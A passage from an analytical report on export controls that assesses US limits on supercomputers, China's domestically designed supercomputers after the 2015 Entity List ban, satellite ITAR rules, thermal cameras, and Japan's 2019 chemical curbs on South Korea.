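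GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the controls, most of which did not address clusters. One was to control the switches and network cards that clusters need, but factories all over the world made them cheaply. Another was to raise the limit to the speed that clusters could reach. On 10 January 2001, about three weeks after the date of GAO's report, Clinton announced an increase in the limit from 28,000 to 85,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited clusters of PCs as one reason.

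### Increases without a military analysis

GAO also objected to the President's reports to Congress. The 1998 Act required him to justify each increase in the Tier 3 speed limit by covering the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses at the new speeds, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the reports covered foreign availability badly and hardly addressed the other two points.

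The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications. A 1998 Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments, listed 172 that Americans had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August increase opened to civilian buyers. The Defense Department agency that wrote this part of the report lacked the resources for its own review, so it took its examples from the Stanford study, using only three of its ten categories.

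The count of 172 is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the Stanford researchers warned, a program that once ran on a machine of a certain speed may also run on a slower one. The government's incomplete knowledge of the buyers was a more serious problem. The researchers had asked US security agencies which countries could make productive use of fast computers, and for which military purposes, but had received few answers.

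Nuclear weapons were the exception. An Energy Department study of June 1998 found that fast computers would help China's programme the most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests and simulation had to replace them. According to the study, India and Pakistan might benefit from machines of between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, since both had collected data from nuclear tests that May. A PC was enough for the crude bombs that a new nuclear state would design. In 2001 the department reported that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. By then the limit for China was 85,000 MTOPS, although exports to Chinese weapons laboratories still needed a licence below that limit.

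GAO repeated the objection in 2002, when the limit reached 190,000. Defense Department officials told GAO they had based the figure on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the department's own military needs. GAO saw this as a reason to study the effects before raising the limit. The State Department disagreed, arguing that American laboratories were themselves moving to clusters and that a foreign weapons designer could do nearly everything on uncontrolled computers, only a little more slowly.

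No one ever made the full assessment. GAO's later notes on *Export Controls* (2000) record "no action taken" on its recommendation that the Defense Department work out how to respond to military gains other countries might make with fast computers, including clusters.

### Whether anyone can control a mass-market machine

The White House argued more simply in 1999 that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were uncontrollable because manufacturers made so many of them. Mass-market processors were in nearly every PC, small enough to carry anywhere, and sold through many channels worldwide. Requiring licences for them would burden a country's own exporters and stop few determined buyers. By January 2001 the Clinton administration "would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware exports", according to Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, though it saw merit in controlling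 some software. Colin Powell, the incoming Secretary of State, said much the same about computers at his confirmation hearing: "if we don't sell them, somebody else will."

Powell's claim was weak for large machines. In 1998 GAO had found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and that none reported losing a sale in a Tier 3 country to a foreign competitor. Two of the three Japanese manufacturers sold nothing to Tier 3, and Japan and Germany had their own controls. In 2001 Japan sold no computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more to China, Russia or India. The Commerce Department replied that the old idea of foreign availability made little sense in a global market. It had a point about PCs, which were available everywhere because American companies sold them everywhere, but for machines with 32 processors it was relying on a forecast.

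The Defense Department was divided in the same way. Some officials believed that clusters could already exceed 190,000 MTOPS and that controls on all fast computers were therefore useless. Others in the department, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought that countries such as China still faced serious obstacles to clustering. A department study in October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the large machines American companies sold, and concluded that clustering did not justify removing export controls on all of those machines.

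The Commerce Department defended the increase by quoting GAO's own 2000 finding that clusters had made the controls ineffective. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and more trouble to use, and that the higher limit let their owners avoid these drawbacks by buying a machine that was easier to use. I find GAO's position consistent, because a control that cannot deny a capability can still make it slower and more laborious to use.

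### Who lost time

The limits rarely amounted to an embargo for civilian buyers. In fiscal year 2001, according to *High Performance Computers*, the Bureau approved 32 licences for fast computers, 22 of them for Tier 3 countries, and denied one. It returned another 39 applications, usually because the exporter did not need a licence. These figures omit any buyer who expected a refusal and never applied. Enforcement after the sale was also weak, with more than 700 checks on how Chinese buyers were using American computers still outstanding in early 2002.

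Weapons laboratories, which needed a licence for a computer of any speed, had the most to lose. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wanted a 7,000-MTOPS computer in January 1996 and could not get one. By May 1999 at the latest, engineers knew how to build clusters with ten times that rating, so a laboratory with the staff to run one would have waited at most about 40 months for a substitute. The wait would have been shorter if it had built a smaller cluster sooner or bought a computer through a civilian firm. It may have been longer for problems that do not divide well between computers.

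### The new measure of 2006

Other supplier countries took time to follow the American increases. The Wassenaar Arrangement's limit was still 28,000 MTOPS when the United States raised its own to 190,000. This annoyed some members, although most of them wanted to drop all controls on computers. The members agreed on 190,000 in December 2002. A year later BIS made it the general American threshold, so computers up to that speed needed a licence only for export to embargoed and sanctioned countries (*High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

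By then hardly anyone defended MTOPS as a measure. In 2004 a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a replacement, adjusted peak performance, and BIS adopted it in April 2006. The new measure counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, the kind that large scientific simulations need. It takes each processor's peak rate R, multiplies it by a weight W, and adds up the results:

adjusted peak performance = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

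A computer's rating is the sum of its processors' peak speeds, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, because vector processors usually come closer to their peak speed in scientific work. The rating is measured in weighted teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion operations per second. A computer with 100 ordinary processors, each capable of 10 billion operations per second, has a peak of one teraflop and a rating of 0.3. One with 100 vector processors of the same speed has a rating of 0.9. The threshold in 2006 was 0.75, so only the second computer would have exceeded it.

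After the change, a buyer could still build a cluster from machines that were each below the threshold. The Commerce Control List still sets a threshold for computers in weighted teraflops, which BIS had raised to 70 by 2021, and a licence exception still refers to Tiers 1 and 3. The thresholds that BIS introduced for AI chips in 2022 apply to individual chips.

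## Designing the denied chip at home: China's supercomputers after 2015

The clusters that worried US officials in 2000 were ordinary PCs wired together. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that worked on the same principle, was the fastest computer in the world by June 2013. It was housed at the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou and ran on Intel chips. In 2014 the US government refused to let Intel supply the next generation of chips, so Tianhe-2's builders designed their own and finished a planned upgrade about two years late. Meanwhile another Chinese team, which already had its own line of processors, built a faster machine without Intel.

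### Tianhe-2 and its planned upgrade

Engineers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, built Tianhe-2 from 16,000 computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node had two Intel Xeons, which are ordinary server processors, and three Xeon Phi coprocessors, whose dozens of simpler cores did most of the arithmetic. The machine's theoretical peak was 54.9 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second).

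The TOP500, published every June and November, ranks the world's fastest computers by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. Tianhe-2 reached about 34 petaflops, nearly twice the speed of the runner-up, Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

Tianhe-2 was expensive and underused. According to *High performance computing in US-China relations* (2015), it had cost at least 2.4 billion yuan ($390 million) by 2013, and the Guangzhou city government paid most of this. Its electricity could cost $100,000 a day. One official called it a giant "without the software to support its thinking soul". In June 2014 its 120 clients used only 34% of its capacity.

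NUDT planned to replace the Xeon Phi chips with their successor, Intel's Knights Landing. Burt (2015), in *U.S. Blocks Intel from Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*, cited reports that the upgrade would take the machine beyond 110 petaflops.

### From a private notice to a public listing

The Commerce Department can tell a single exporter that it needs a licence for a sale that the published rules would otherwise allow. In August 2014 it gave Intel such a notice, covering Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for supercomputing projects by Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The department refused Intel's licence application, as Intel confirmed in CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

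The United States acted publicly on 18 February 2015, when BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) listed NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS said that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A, and that the government believed both served "nuclear explosive activities". BIS published no evidence, but the suspicion was plausible, because the United States itself has relied on simulation since it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992.

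The four bodies now needed a licence for every item subject to the American regulations, but BIS said it would review applications case by case. In the same rule, it set a presumption of denial for seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that it accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. Case-by-case review probably made little difference to Tianhe-2, since the department had already refused Intel's application.

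The press did not report the ban until April 2015, so many accounts date it to that month, eight months after Intel's notice. The ban was narrow because it named users, not products. Inspur was not on the list, and other Chinese organisations could still buy the same chips. In August 2015 China began requiring licences for exports of its own fast supercomputing hardware, although it exported little of it.

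### The Matrix-2000

NUDT's substitute was the Matrix-2000. It derives from a digital signal processor, a type of chip made for streams of data such as radar or sound, which NUDT adapted for more general calculation. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, reported its specifications from slides that attendees of a conference had posted that September. Each chip has 128 cores and a peak of 2.4576 teraflops, more than double the old Xeon Phi's 1.0. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, would have 17,792 nodes with two of these chips in each:

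2 × 17,792 × 2.4576 teraflops ≈ 87.5 petaflops

The slides gave a total peak of 94.97 petaflops. The remaining 7.5 came from Intel Xeons, two to a node, which the centre kept. NUDT had replaced the coprocessor but not the main processor. Expanding the machine beyond its original 16,000 nodes also required nearly 3,600 more Xeons, whose origin is not public. NUDT may have had spares. It also had a way to buy more, since BIS reported in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that NUDT had been obtaining goods since 2015 under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses not on the list. BIS did not specify the goods.

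The Matrix-2000 was about a fifth slower than Knights Landing, the chip originally planned, which had a peak of about 3 teraflops. The machine's total came to 86% of the 110 petaflops that press reports had given for the original plan. But the upgrade more than doubled the memory, from 1.4 to 3.4 petabytes, and hardly raised the power consumption.

### How late the upgrade was

No public contract gives a delivery date for the Knights Landing chips. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought that without the embargo the upgrade would have come well before June 2016. Intel formally launched the chip that month, so an earlier upgrade would have required deliveries before the launch.

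The finishing date is also uncertain. NUDT was still upgrading the machine in September 2017, and the first measured result, 61.4 petaflops, appeared in the June 2018 ranking.

| Date of the upgrade without the ban | Delay to September 2017, upgrade under way | Delay to June 2018, first ranked result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 27 months | 36 months |
| December 2015 | 21 months | 30 months |
| June 2016 | 15 months | 24 months |

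Two years is a fair single estimate. Counting from the notice to Intel would give an inflated 37 to 46 months.

The centre went without a faster machine during those years, but it kept Tianhe-2. Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, told the blog of SC16, a supercomputing conference, that Tianhe-2 was about as powerful as Titan and Sequoia combined, the latter a machine at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. If Chinese weapons designers were using Tianhe-2, they could continue to do so, and most of its capacity had been idle in 2014.

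### Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese computer in Wuxi, near Shanghai, ranked first in the TOP500 with 93 petaflops on Linpack and a peak of 125. Its 40,960 processors were Chinese. Because it came 16 months after the Entity List rule, it looked like a response to the ban.

TaihuLight's history makes it very unlikely that its processor was begun in response to the embargo. The machine's developer, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, had installed a smaller computer, BlueLight, in Jinan in 2011. BlueLight reached 0.8 petaflops with the SW1600, a 16-core chip from the third generation of China's ShenWei line. In Feldman's account, the next chip was TaihuLight's SW26010, which had 260 cores and was about 22 times as fast. A team starting from nothing in August 2014 would have had 22 months to design a processor, get it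 made, correct its faults and assemble more than 40,000 into a working computer. Designing a new processor alone normally takes several years. By June 2016, according to Dongarra, rumours of two Chinese machines of about 100 petaflops had circulated for over a year. Feldman concluded that the embargo "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline".

The 2015 ban did not apply to this team. CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019) credits the design of the SW26010 to the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which BIS later described as owned by a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff. The United States did not add the Wuxi institute to the Entity List until 2019, four years after it restricted the military university whose machine used American chips and was slower than the one built with the SW26010.

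TaihuLight's slow memory was a serious weakness. Each processor could read 136.5 gigabytes per second from memory while performing about 3,060 billion operations per second, or 0.045 bytes per operation. A 64-bit number takes up eight bytes, so the processor could do about 180 operations in the time it took to fetch a single number. This had little effect on TaihuLight's Linpack score because Linpack reuses each number many times, but it lowered the score on HPCG, a benchmark that moves much more data. TaihuLight managed 0.371 petaflops on HPCG, 0.3% of its peak. Tianhe-2, an older machine with Intel chips, was faster at about 0.6 petaflops, 1.1% of its smaller peak.

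The Sunway TaihuLight was also hard to program. Most of its cores had no ordinary data cache, the small, fast memory that a processor fills automatically. Each instead had 64 kilobytes of local memory, and programmers had to write instructions to move data in and out. *Massively Scaling Seismic Processing on Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer* (2019) reports that the most effective ways to speed up a program on the machine are largely ways of managing this memory. Software written for Intel processors had to be adapted for the machine.

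Dongarra judged that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine". Three programs written for it were finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific computing. Two ran at 30 to 40 petaflops. The third, an atmospheric model that used a different mathematical method, ran at about 1.5 petaflops.

The ban therefore delayed China as a whole much less than it delayed Guangzhou. Without it, the upgraded Tianhe-2 would probably have become the country's first computer with a peak of 100 petaflops, between mid-2015 and mid-2016. Instead, the first was TaihuLight, in June 2016. The national delay was at most a year and possibly zero, though users with memory-heavy programs got a less suitable machine.

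### The listings of 2019 and 2021

China's next goal was an exascale computer, capable of at least one exaflop (1,000 petaflops). According to The Next Platform, a trade publication, the government had three teams working on separate designs: the makers of TaihuLight, NUDT, and the server company Sugon. In June 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to all three. O'Keeffe (2019), in *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions*, described the measure as cutting the developers off from American technology.

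BIS listed the Wuxi institute, Sugon and three Sugon affiliates, citing Sugon's public statements about military customers. One affiliate, Hygon, designed x86 server processors, the same family as Intel's Xeons. Hygon's parent had set up two joint ventures with AMD, Intel's American rival. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for the new entries and changed NUDT's entry to the same terms.

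In April 2021 another BIS rule, also called *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), added seven more organisations. Four were the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The others were a chip design centre in Shanghai, Sunway Microelectronics, and Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin. BIS said they had bought American goods for activities supporting China's military, its modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction. Phytium also sold to civilian buyers, and Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) pictured one of its laptops at a trade show.

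### Exascale machines that China did not submit

China stopped entering its fastest computers in the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the change to around 2021, while Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, puts China's last Linpack submission in 2019. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results. The usual explanation is that China wanted to avoid American attention. *High performance computing in US-China relations* warned in 2015 that cutting the links between the two countries' developers would make China's work harder to see.

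What outsiders know comes from scientific papers whose authors used the machines. The best documented is TaihuLight's successor, which analysts call New Sunway or OceanLight. In *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), researchers describe an experiment on 107,520 of its processors, with almost 42 million cores. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the machine 102,400 nodes with a peak of 13.824 teraflops each:

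102,400 × 13.824 teraflops ≈ 1,416 petaflops, or 1.4 exaflops

The designers had expected the machine to reach about 70% of its peak speed on Linpack, which would have been almost exactly one exaflop. The first American computer to pass that mark was Frontier at Oak Ridge, in 2022.

In 2016 China announced that it would build an exascale system by 2020, while the United States was aiming for 2023. New Sunway was running by October 2021 at the latest, so it was no more than ten months late if the deadline was the end of 2020. Ordinary slippage or the pandemic could account for the delay.

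The 2019 listing may have hurt one of the other teams more. *New Sunway*, a web page that collects public information about the machine, cites a November 2021 headline that counted two Chinese exascale systems as operational and one as delayed. Papers had revealed New Sunway and NUDT's Tianhe-3, so the delayed system was most likely Sugon's. Sugon also had the closest ties to an American chip designer. The headline gives no cause for the delay, but a delay at Sugon is what one would expect if listings do the most harm to projects that depend on foreign designs.

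Nobody outside China has confirmed where these processors were made. Feldman named only a Shanghai design centre as the SW26010's maker, and the process node was secret. The Next Platform assumed 28 nanometres for that chip and 14 for its successor, probably at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. If so, China reached exascale by using more than 100,000 chips made on a process several years behind the best. The limits of Chinese factories would matter more for products needed in the millions.

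### LineShine

China returned to first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, at the Shenzhen centre. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for El Capitan, the Livermore laboratory's newest machine. BIS had added the Shenzhen centre to the Entity List in 2021. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) names Lu Yutong, a professor there, as the team's leader, and the 2015 Entity List notice gives the same university as the Guangzhou centre's address. LineShine was still first in November 2026, when, according to TOP500 (2026), China reported no other large new system.

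LineShine has no separate accelerators. Its processor, the LX2, has 304 cores with built-in circuits for multiplying matrices. It also has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked chips beside the processor that supply data quickly. This largely fixes the weakness of the Sunway designs, which was slow memory.

| Machine | Public since | Main chips | Peak (petaflops) | Linpack (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth, bytes per operation |
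|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi | 54.9 | about 34 | not compared |
| TaihuLight | June 2016 | SW26010 | 125 | 93 | 0.045 |
| Tianhe-2A | September 2017 | Intel Xeon and Matrix-2000 | 95 | 61.4 | not compared |
| New Sunway | October 2021 | SW26010-Pro | about 1,420 | not submitted | 0.022 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | LX2 | 2,736 | 2,198 | 0.066 |

LineShine also leads on HPCG, at 22 petaflops. But it ranks fourth on a related benchmark of the low-precision arithmetic that AI mostly uses, with less than half El Capitan's speed. El Capitan also does about 17% more work for the same electricity. Andrew Rohl, who directs Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, warned in Liu (2026), *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, that the TOP500 is a poor guide to who has the best AI capability.

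Chinese officials present LineShine as wholly domestic. This is hard to verify because, as Dongarra notes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), the chip's manufacturer and process are undisclosed. Tom's Hardware reports that the design has been attributed to Huawei and suggests, by elimination, that SMIC is the most likely manufacturer. The design also relies on technology licensed from Arm, a British company, according to Investor.bg's *Китай отне короната на САЩ при суперкомпютрите*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times article. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in the article, calls general-purpose processors a gap in the American controls and wants tighter limits on exporting them to China and manufacturing them for China.

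### Whether the ban backfired

*Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary by China's state news agency Xinhua, claims that the 2015 ban and its successors became "a catalyst for innovation" and that LineShine exists partly because of them. Some Western observers had made a weaker version of the claim a decade earlier. Dongarra said at SC16 that China invested heavily in supercomputing research after the ban. In CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips*, Steve Conway, an analyst at the research firm IDC, took the more cautious view that China had already decided to move to its own processors and that the ban strengthened its resolve.

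Conway's version fits the dates better. The ShenWei line was in its third generation by 2011, so the 2015 ban cannot have started it. LineShine is also weak evidence for Xinhua's argument. According to Dongarra's report, its hardware development began in 2023, eight years after the first listings but only a year after the United States imposed much broader restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. If American policy pushed LineShine's designers towards a machine without accelerators, the 2022 rules are the more likely cause.

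The Matrix-2000 is the strongest evidence that the embargo backfired. When NUDT could not buy the Intel chip it had planned to use, it built its own and gained experience it would not have had as an Intel customer. Intel lost a large order and a long-standing customer. But the Matrix-2000 arrived late and was slower than the Intel chip, and nobody has shown that the experience put China ahead of where its other two teams would have taken it.

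The rival view, that the ban barely harmed China or benefited the United States, has better support at the national level. China had a 100-petaflop machine roughly on time and an exascale one within a year of its target, and weapons designers could keep using Tianhe-2 throughout. Even so, a two-year delay at a leading centre is a real setback, and the 2019 listing may have delayed Sugon for longer. The American government also had a reason to refuse exports regardless of any delay, since it did not want American companies to equip a suspected nuclear weapons programme.

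The ban's net effect is uncertain. China has not published what its home-made machines cost, or how many it would have built with unrestricted access to American chips, so nobody can calculate how long the ban delayed it in reaching that number. NUDT's plans from before August 2014 are not public either. The ban may merely have brought forward a planned switch to NUDT's own accelerators in a later Tianhe, or it may have created a competitor to Intel where NUDT had meant to keep using Intel's chips.

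## Buying from another country: satellites, thermal cameras and chip chemicals

China's military university had to design its own accelerator after 2014 because American companies made all the leading alternatives to Intel's chip. A target that can buy from a maker outside the control doesn't have to design its own, and may wait no longer than an ordinary customer. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, recommends using export controls only where the target has no other workable way to get the technology. Officials who follow that advice still have to guess how soon another seller will appear. A French company took six years to put a satellite sold as free of American parts on a Chinese rocket, while a Belgian plant began replacing Japan's supply of a chip chemical within weeks of Japan requiring individual export licences for it.

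### Satellites after 1999

Since 1976 the United States has mostly treated commercial satellites as arms, keeping them on the Munitions List. The State Department administers this list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. According to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a research institute commentary, the exceptions are 1996 to 1998 and the period since 2014.

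Officials worried more about the missile technology in the rockets than about the satellites they carried. From 1988 American law allowed American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets. After the Tiananmen Square killings, each launch needed a presidential waiver, and armed guards watched the satellite until launch. Two Chinese launches then failed, one in 1995 with a satellite from the American company Hughes and one in 1996 with Intelsat 708, built by Space Systems/Loral. An insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would arrange cover for more launches. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee and invited engineers from Hughes, Loral and several European firms, but no American officials. The US government later fined Hughes and Loral heavily, mainly for what their engineers had told the Chinese about the rocket. In 1998 Congress passed a law returning satellites to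 the Munitions List from March 1999.

The law barred Chinese operators from buying American satellites and Chinese rockets from carrying any satellite with American parts. The restriction on launches reached much further, because the munitions rules have no equivalent of the 25% allowance for American content in dual-use goods. One American chip was enough to keep a French satellite off a Chinese rocket. This put substantial launch business at risk. Chinese rockets had flown 7 of the 21 launches for Iridium, an American satellite telephone network, between 1997 and 1999.

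Alcatel Space of France began marketing satellites without American parts, which the industry called "ITAR-free", in 2002. The first one launched from China flew on 12 April 2005. That December the company, by then Alcatel Alenia Space, announced an order from China Satellite Communication Corporation for Chinasat 6B, a 4.6-tonne television satellite. It was the company's fourth ITAR-free satellite for a Chinese customer or a Chinese launch, according to *Alcatel wins Chinese satellite contract* (2005) on the news site Space Today. A Long March 3B rocket put it into orbit on 5 July 2007 (*China launches communications satellite*, Space Today, 2007). The builder, by then renamed Thales Alenia Space, was still the only Western company with a product line designed to avoid the American export rules, according to *China Launches New Communications Satellite* on Space.com.

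Based on these dates, a customer who wanted to launch a Western satellite from China when the rule took effect had to wait about six years. One who ordered in December 2005 waited 19 months, which is quick for any large satellite, so by then the rule hardly delayed Chinese buyers.

Chinasat 6B was a Spacebus 4000, the most profitable model in the French ITAR-free range. But Hoffner recounts that a State Department investigation found the Spacebus 4000 had never been free of controlled American parts, contrary to the advertising. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had neglected to get export licences, and they later paid fines. By 2013 Thales Alenia had dropped the whole ITAR-free range. The most successful foreign substitute had therefore depended on controlled American parts that were exported without licences. A satellite with no such parts would probably have taken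 the French longer than six years.

### What China lost, and for how long

The rules had little effect on Chinese rockets. They "failed completely" to slow rocket development because China's own demand for launches was so strong, according to de Selding's article *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant* in the trade publication Space Intel Report. They did stunt China's growth as a seller of launches to foreigners, since most foreign satellites contained American parts. Congress had acted to stop American engineers from helping to fix Chinese rockets, and the engineers had no occasion to do so when a Chinese rocket carried a French satellite. The availability of satellites from other countries therefore defeated the ban, but not necessarily its original purpose.

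China was also building its own satellites. Its first large modern communications satellite, built on the DFH-4 platform, launched in October 2006 and failed in orbit, so the French product was the safer choice for some years. Two decades later, China's satellite industry is much stronger. Scherer (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, finds that China has a large, vertically integrated spacecraft manufacturing base and leads in navigation and Earth observation satellites, but still lacks fully operational reusable rockets and a large modern internet constellation. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, judges the country basically self-sufficient in radiation-resistant chips for space, though behind the leading Western firms.

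An embargo on satellite hardware doesn't stop a buyer from paying to use someone else's satellite. The analyst James Lewis had noted in a CSIS report that militarily useful satellite services were for sale on the international market.

The fullest attempt to draw a general lesson is *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* (Hwang and Weinstein, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hwang and Weinstein conclude that the satellite controls hindered rivals without barring them, and lost much of their effect as cutting-edge technology became an ordinary product. They attribute the controls' temporary success to the concentration of key suppliers in a few places when the policy began, and argue that such controls are weak where many interchangeable suppliers are spread over many countries. In their view, a motivated rival will eventually get the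 technology, but controls can help determine when.

That fits the French case fairly well. The suppliers were concentrated enough that Alcatel apparently could not avoid American parts even while trying to, and the State Department could end the trade once it found out. However, Hoffner does not say how many of the satellites sold to China contained such parts.

### How much the rule cost American manufacturers

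The satellite rule is known mainly for the harm it did to the American satellite industry. In December 2000, less than two years after the rule took effect, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* reported that the American share of the world market had fallen from 75% to 45%, according to the Satellite Industry Association. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory also found a decline, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Companies surveyed for that study reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. A second government survey, published in 2014, put the loss at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012.

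A 2025 article in the Foreign Service Journal, a magazine for American diplomats, repeats the story that the law inadvertently strengthened European competitors. The Center for European Policy Analysis argues that the United States gave up a chance at global leadership by controlling satellite exports, without affecting what its opponents could do.

Hoffner disputes most of this. The American share was already returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached a record 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the Munitions List. The usual baseline of 1996–98 is also misleading, because the statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Many of the satellites counted in those years had been ordered under the same strict rules that supposedly caused the later collapse. The collapse coincided with the end of the dot-com boom,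 when Iridium and its competitor Globalstar went bankrupt and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned constellation. Europe had its own reasons to build a satellite industry, and it launched test satellites for its Galileo navigation system regardless of American export policy.

The lag between order and launch is the most damaging of these points. If the Association's 2000 figure also counted satellites at launch, nearly all of the fall to 45% involved satellites ordered before the rule existed. The rule may still have reduced later sales. Satellites launched between 2002 and 2005 were mostly ordered between about 1998 and 2002, when the new rule and the telecoms crash were both deterring buyers, and market shares alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. The surveys of lost sales are more direct evidence, although the companies that answered them wanted looser rules.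 The harm was probably real, but smaller and shorter than is usually claimed.

Congress partly reversed the policy in its defence authorisation act for 2013, and control of commercial satellite exports returned to the Commerce Department in November 2014. But no American content, "regardless of significance", could go to China, even inside a foreign-made item, as Kevin Wolf, the department's head of export controls, explained in 2016. China was the main market for ITAR-free satellites, so the reform did nothing for the customers who had the most reason to want them. SpaceNews reported that in October 2024 the Commerce Department removed more licence requirements for Britain, Canada, Australia and Western European partners, but not for China.

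### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms an image from the heat that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. Soldiers use it to aim at night, and firefighters and building inspectors use much the same equipment. The sensor in most of these cameras is a microbolometer, a chip covered with tiny resistors, one for each pixel. Heat changes their resistance, and a circuit underneath turns the changes into a picture. Sensors for long-range missile guidance usually need refrigeration, but a microbolometer works at room temperature, which makes it cheap enough for ordinary customers. Honeywell, an American company, developed it with US military money in the 1980s.

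American export rules for thermal cameras depend on pixel count and frame rate. Cameras limited to nine frames a second face much lighter control because their image lags too far behind a moving target, and manufacturers sell nine-frame versions for export. In May 2009 BIS dropped the licence requirement for cameras with up to 111,000 pixels and 60 frames a second exported to 36 friendly countries, which did not include China. The pixel limit was just high enough to cover a common sensor of 384 by 288 pixels, which has 110,592.

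France again offered a way around the American controls. A government laboratory in Grenoble had developed a microbolometer that used a different material, amorphous silicon, and the company ULIS was founded in 2002 to sell it. France belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement and controlled exports of the same kinds of sensor, but the United States could not veto its sales. Chinese camera makers such as Dali, in Hangzhou, bought French sensors for their cameras.

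The Chinese companies Guide Infrared of Wuhan, founded in 1999, and Raytron of Yantai, founded in 2009, were making their own thermal sensors, called microbolometers, by the second half of the 2010s. In the spring of 2020, when many employers wanted to check workers for fever, Chinese firms were ready to supply thermal cameras. Reuters reported that April that Amazon had bought 1,500 of them from Dahua, a Chinese surveillance company that the United States had put on the Entity List six months earlier. The listing did not stop private American companies from buying Dahua's products.

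Market shares are harder to measure. Customs statistics do not separate thermal cameras neatly from other instruments, and commercial researchers' estimates depend on what they count. Chinese makers sell many cheap cameras, so their share is larger by units sold than by revenue. Still, China clearly went from importing its sensors to exporting finished cameras in well under twenty years.

The length of the delay also depends on whether the target wanted to buy cameras or make sensors. From about 2002, Chinese civilian buyers could get ordinary thermal cameras with French sensors, so the American rule delayed them little. Chinese production of microbolometers trailed American production by some twenty years, but a newcomer would have trailed even without an embargo, and no one can say by how much. The French sensors probably shortened the gap, since they gave Chinese firms customers and experience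 with cameras while they learned to make the sensor, the most difficult part.

### Three chemicals for South Korean factories

In the satellite case, a new seller took years to appear. When Japan tightened its export controls on three chemicals used by South Korean chip and display makers, at least one of the chemicals already had other sellers.

Japan's trade ministry announced the measure on 1 July 2019, and it took effect three days later. Until then Japanese exporters could ship the chemicals to South Korea under bulk licences, each of which covered many deliveries. Now they needed a separate licence for every contract, with details of the product and its end user. In August the ministry also took South Korea off its list of trusted destinations. It said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the materials, which have military uses. Most press reports treated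 the measure as retaliation for South Korean Supreme Court rulings of 2018, which ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. The public consultation in Japan drew 40,666 responses, 95% of them in favour.

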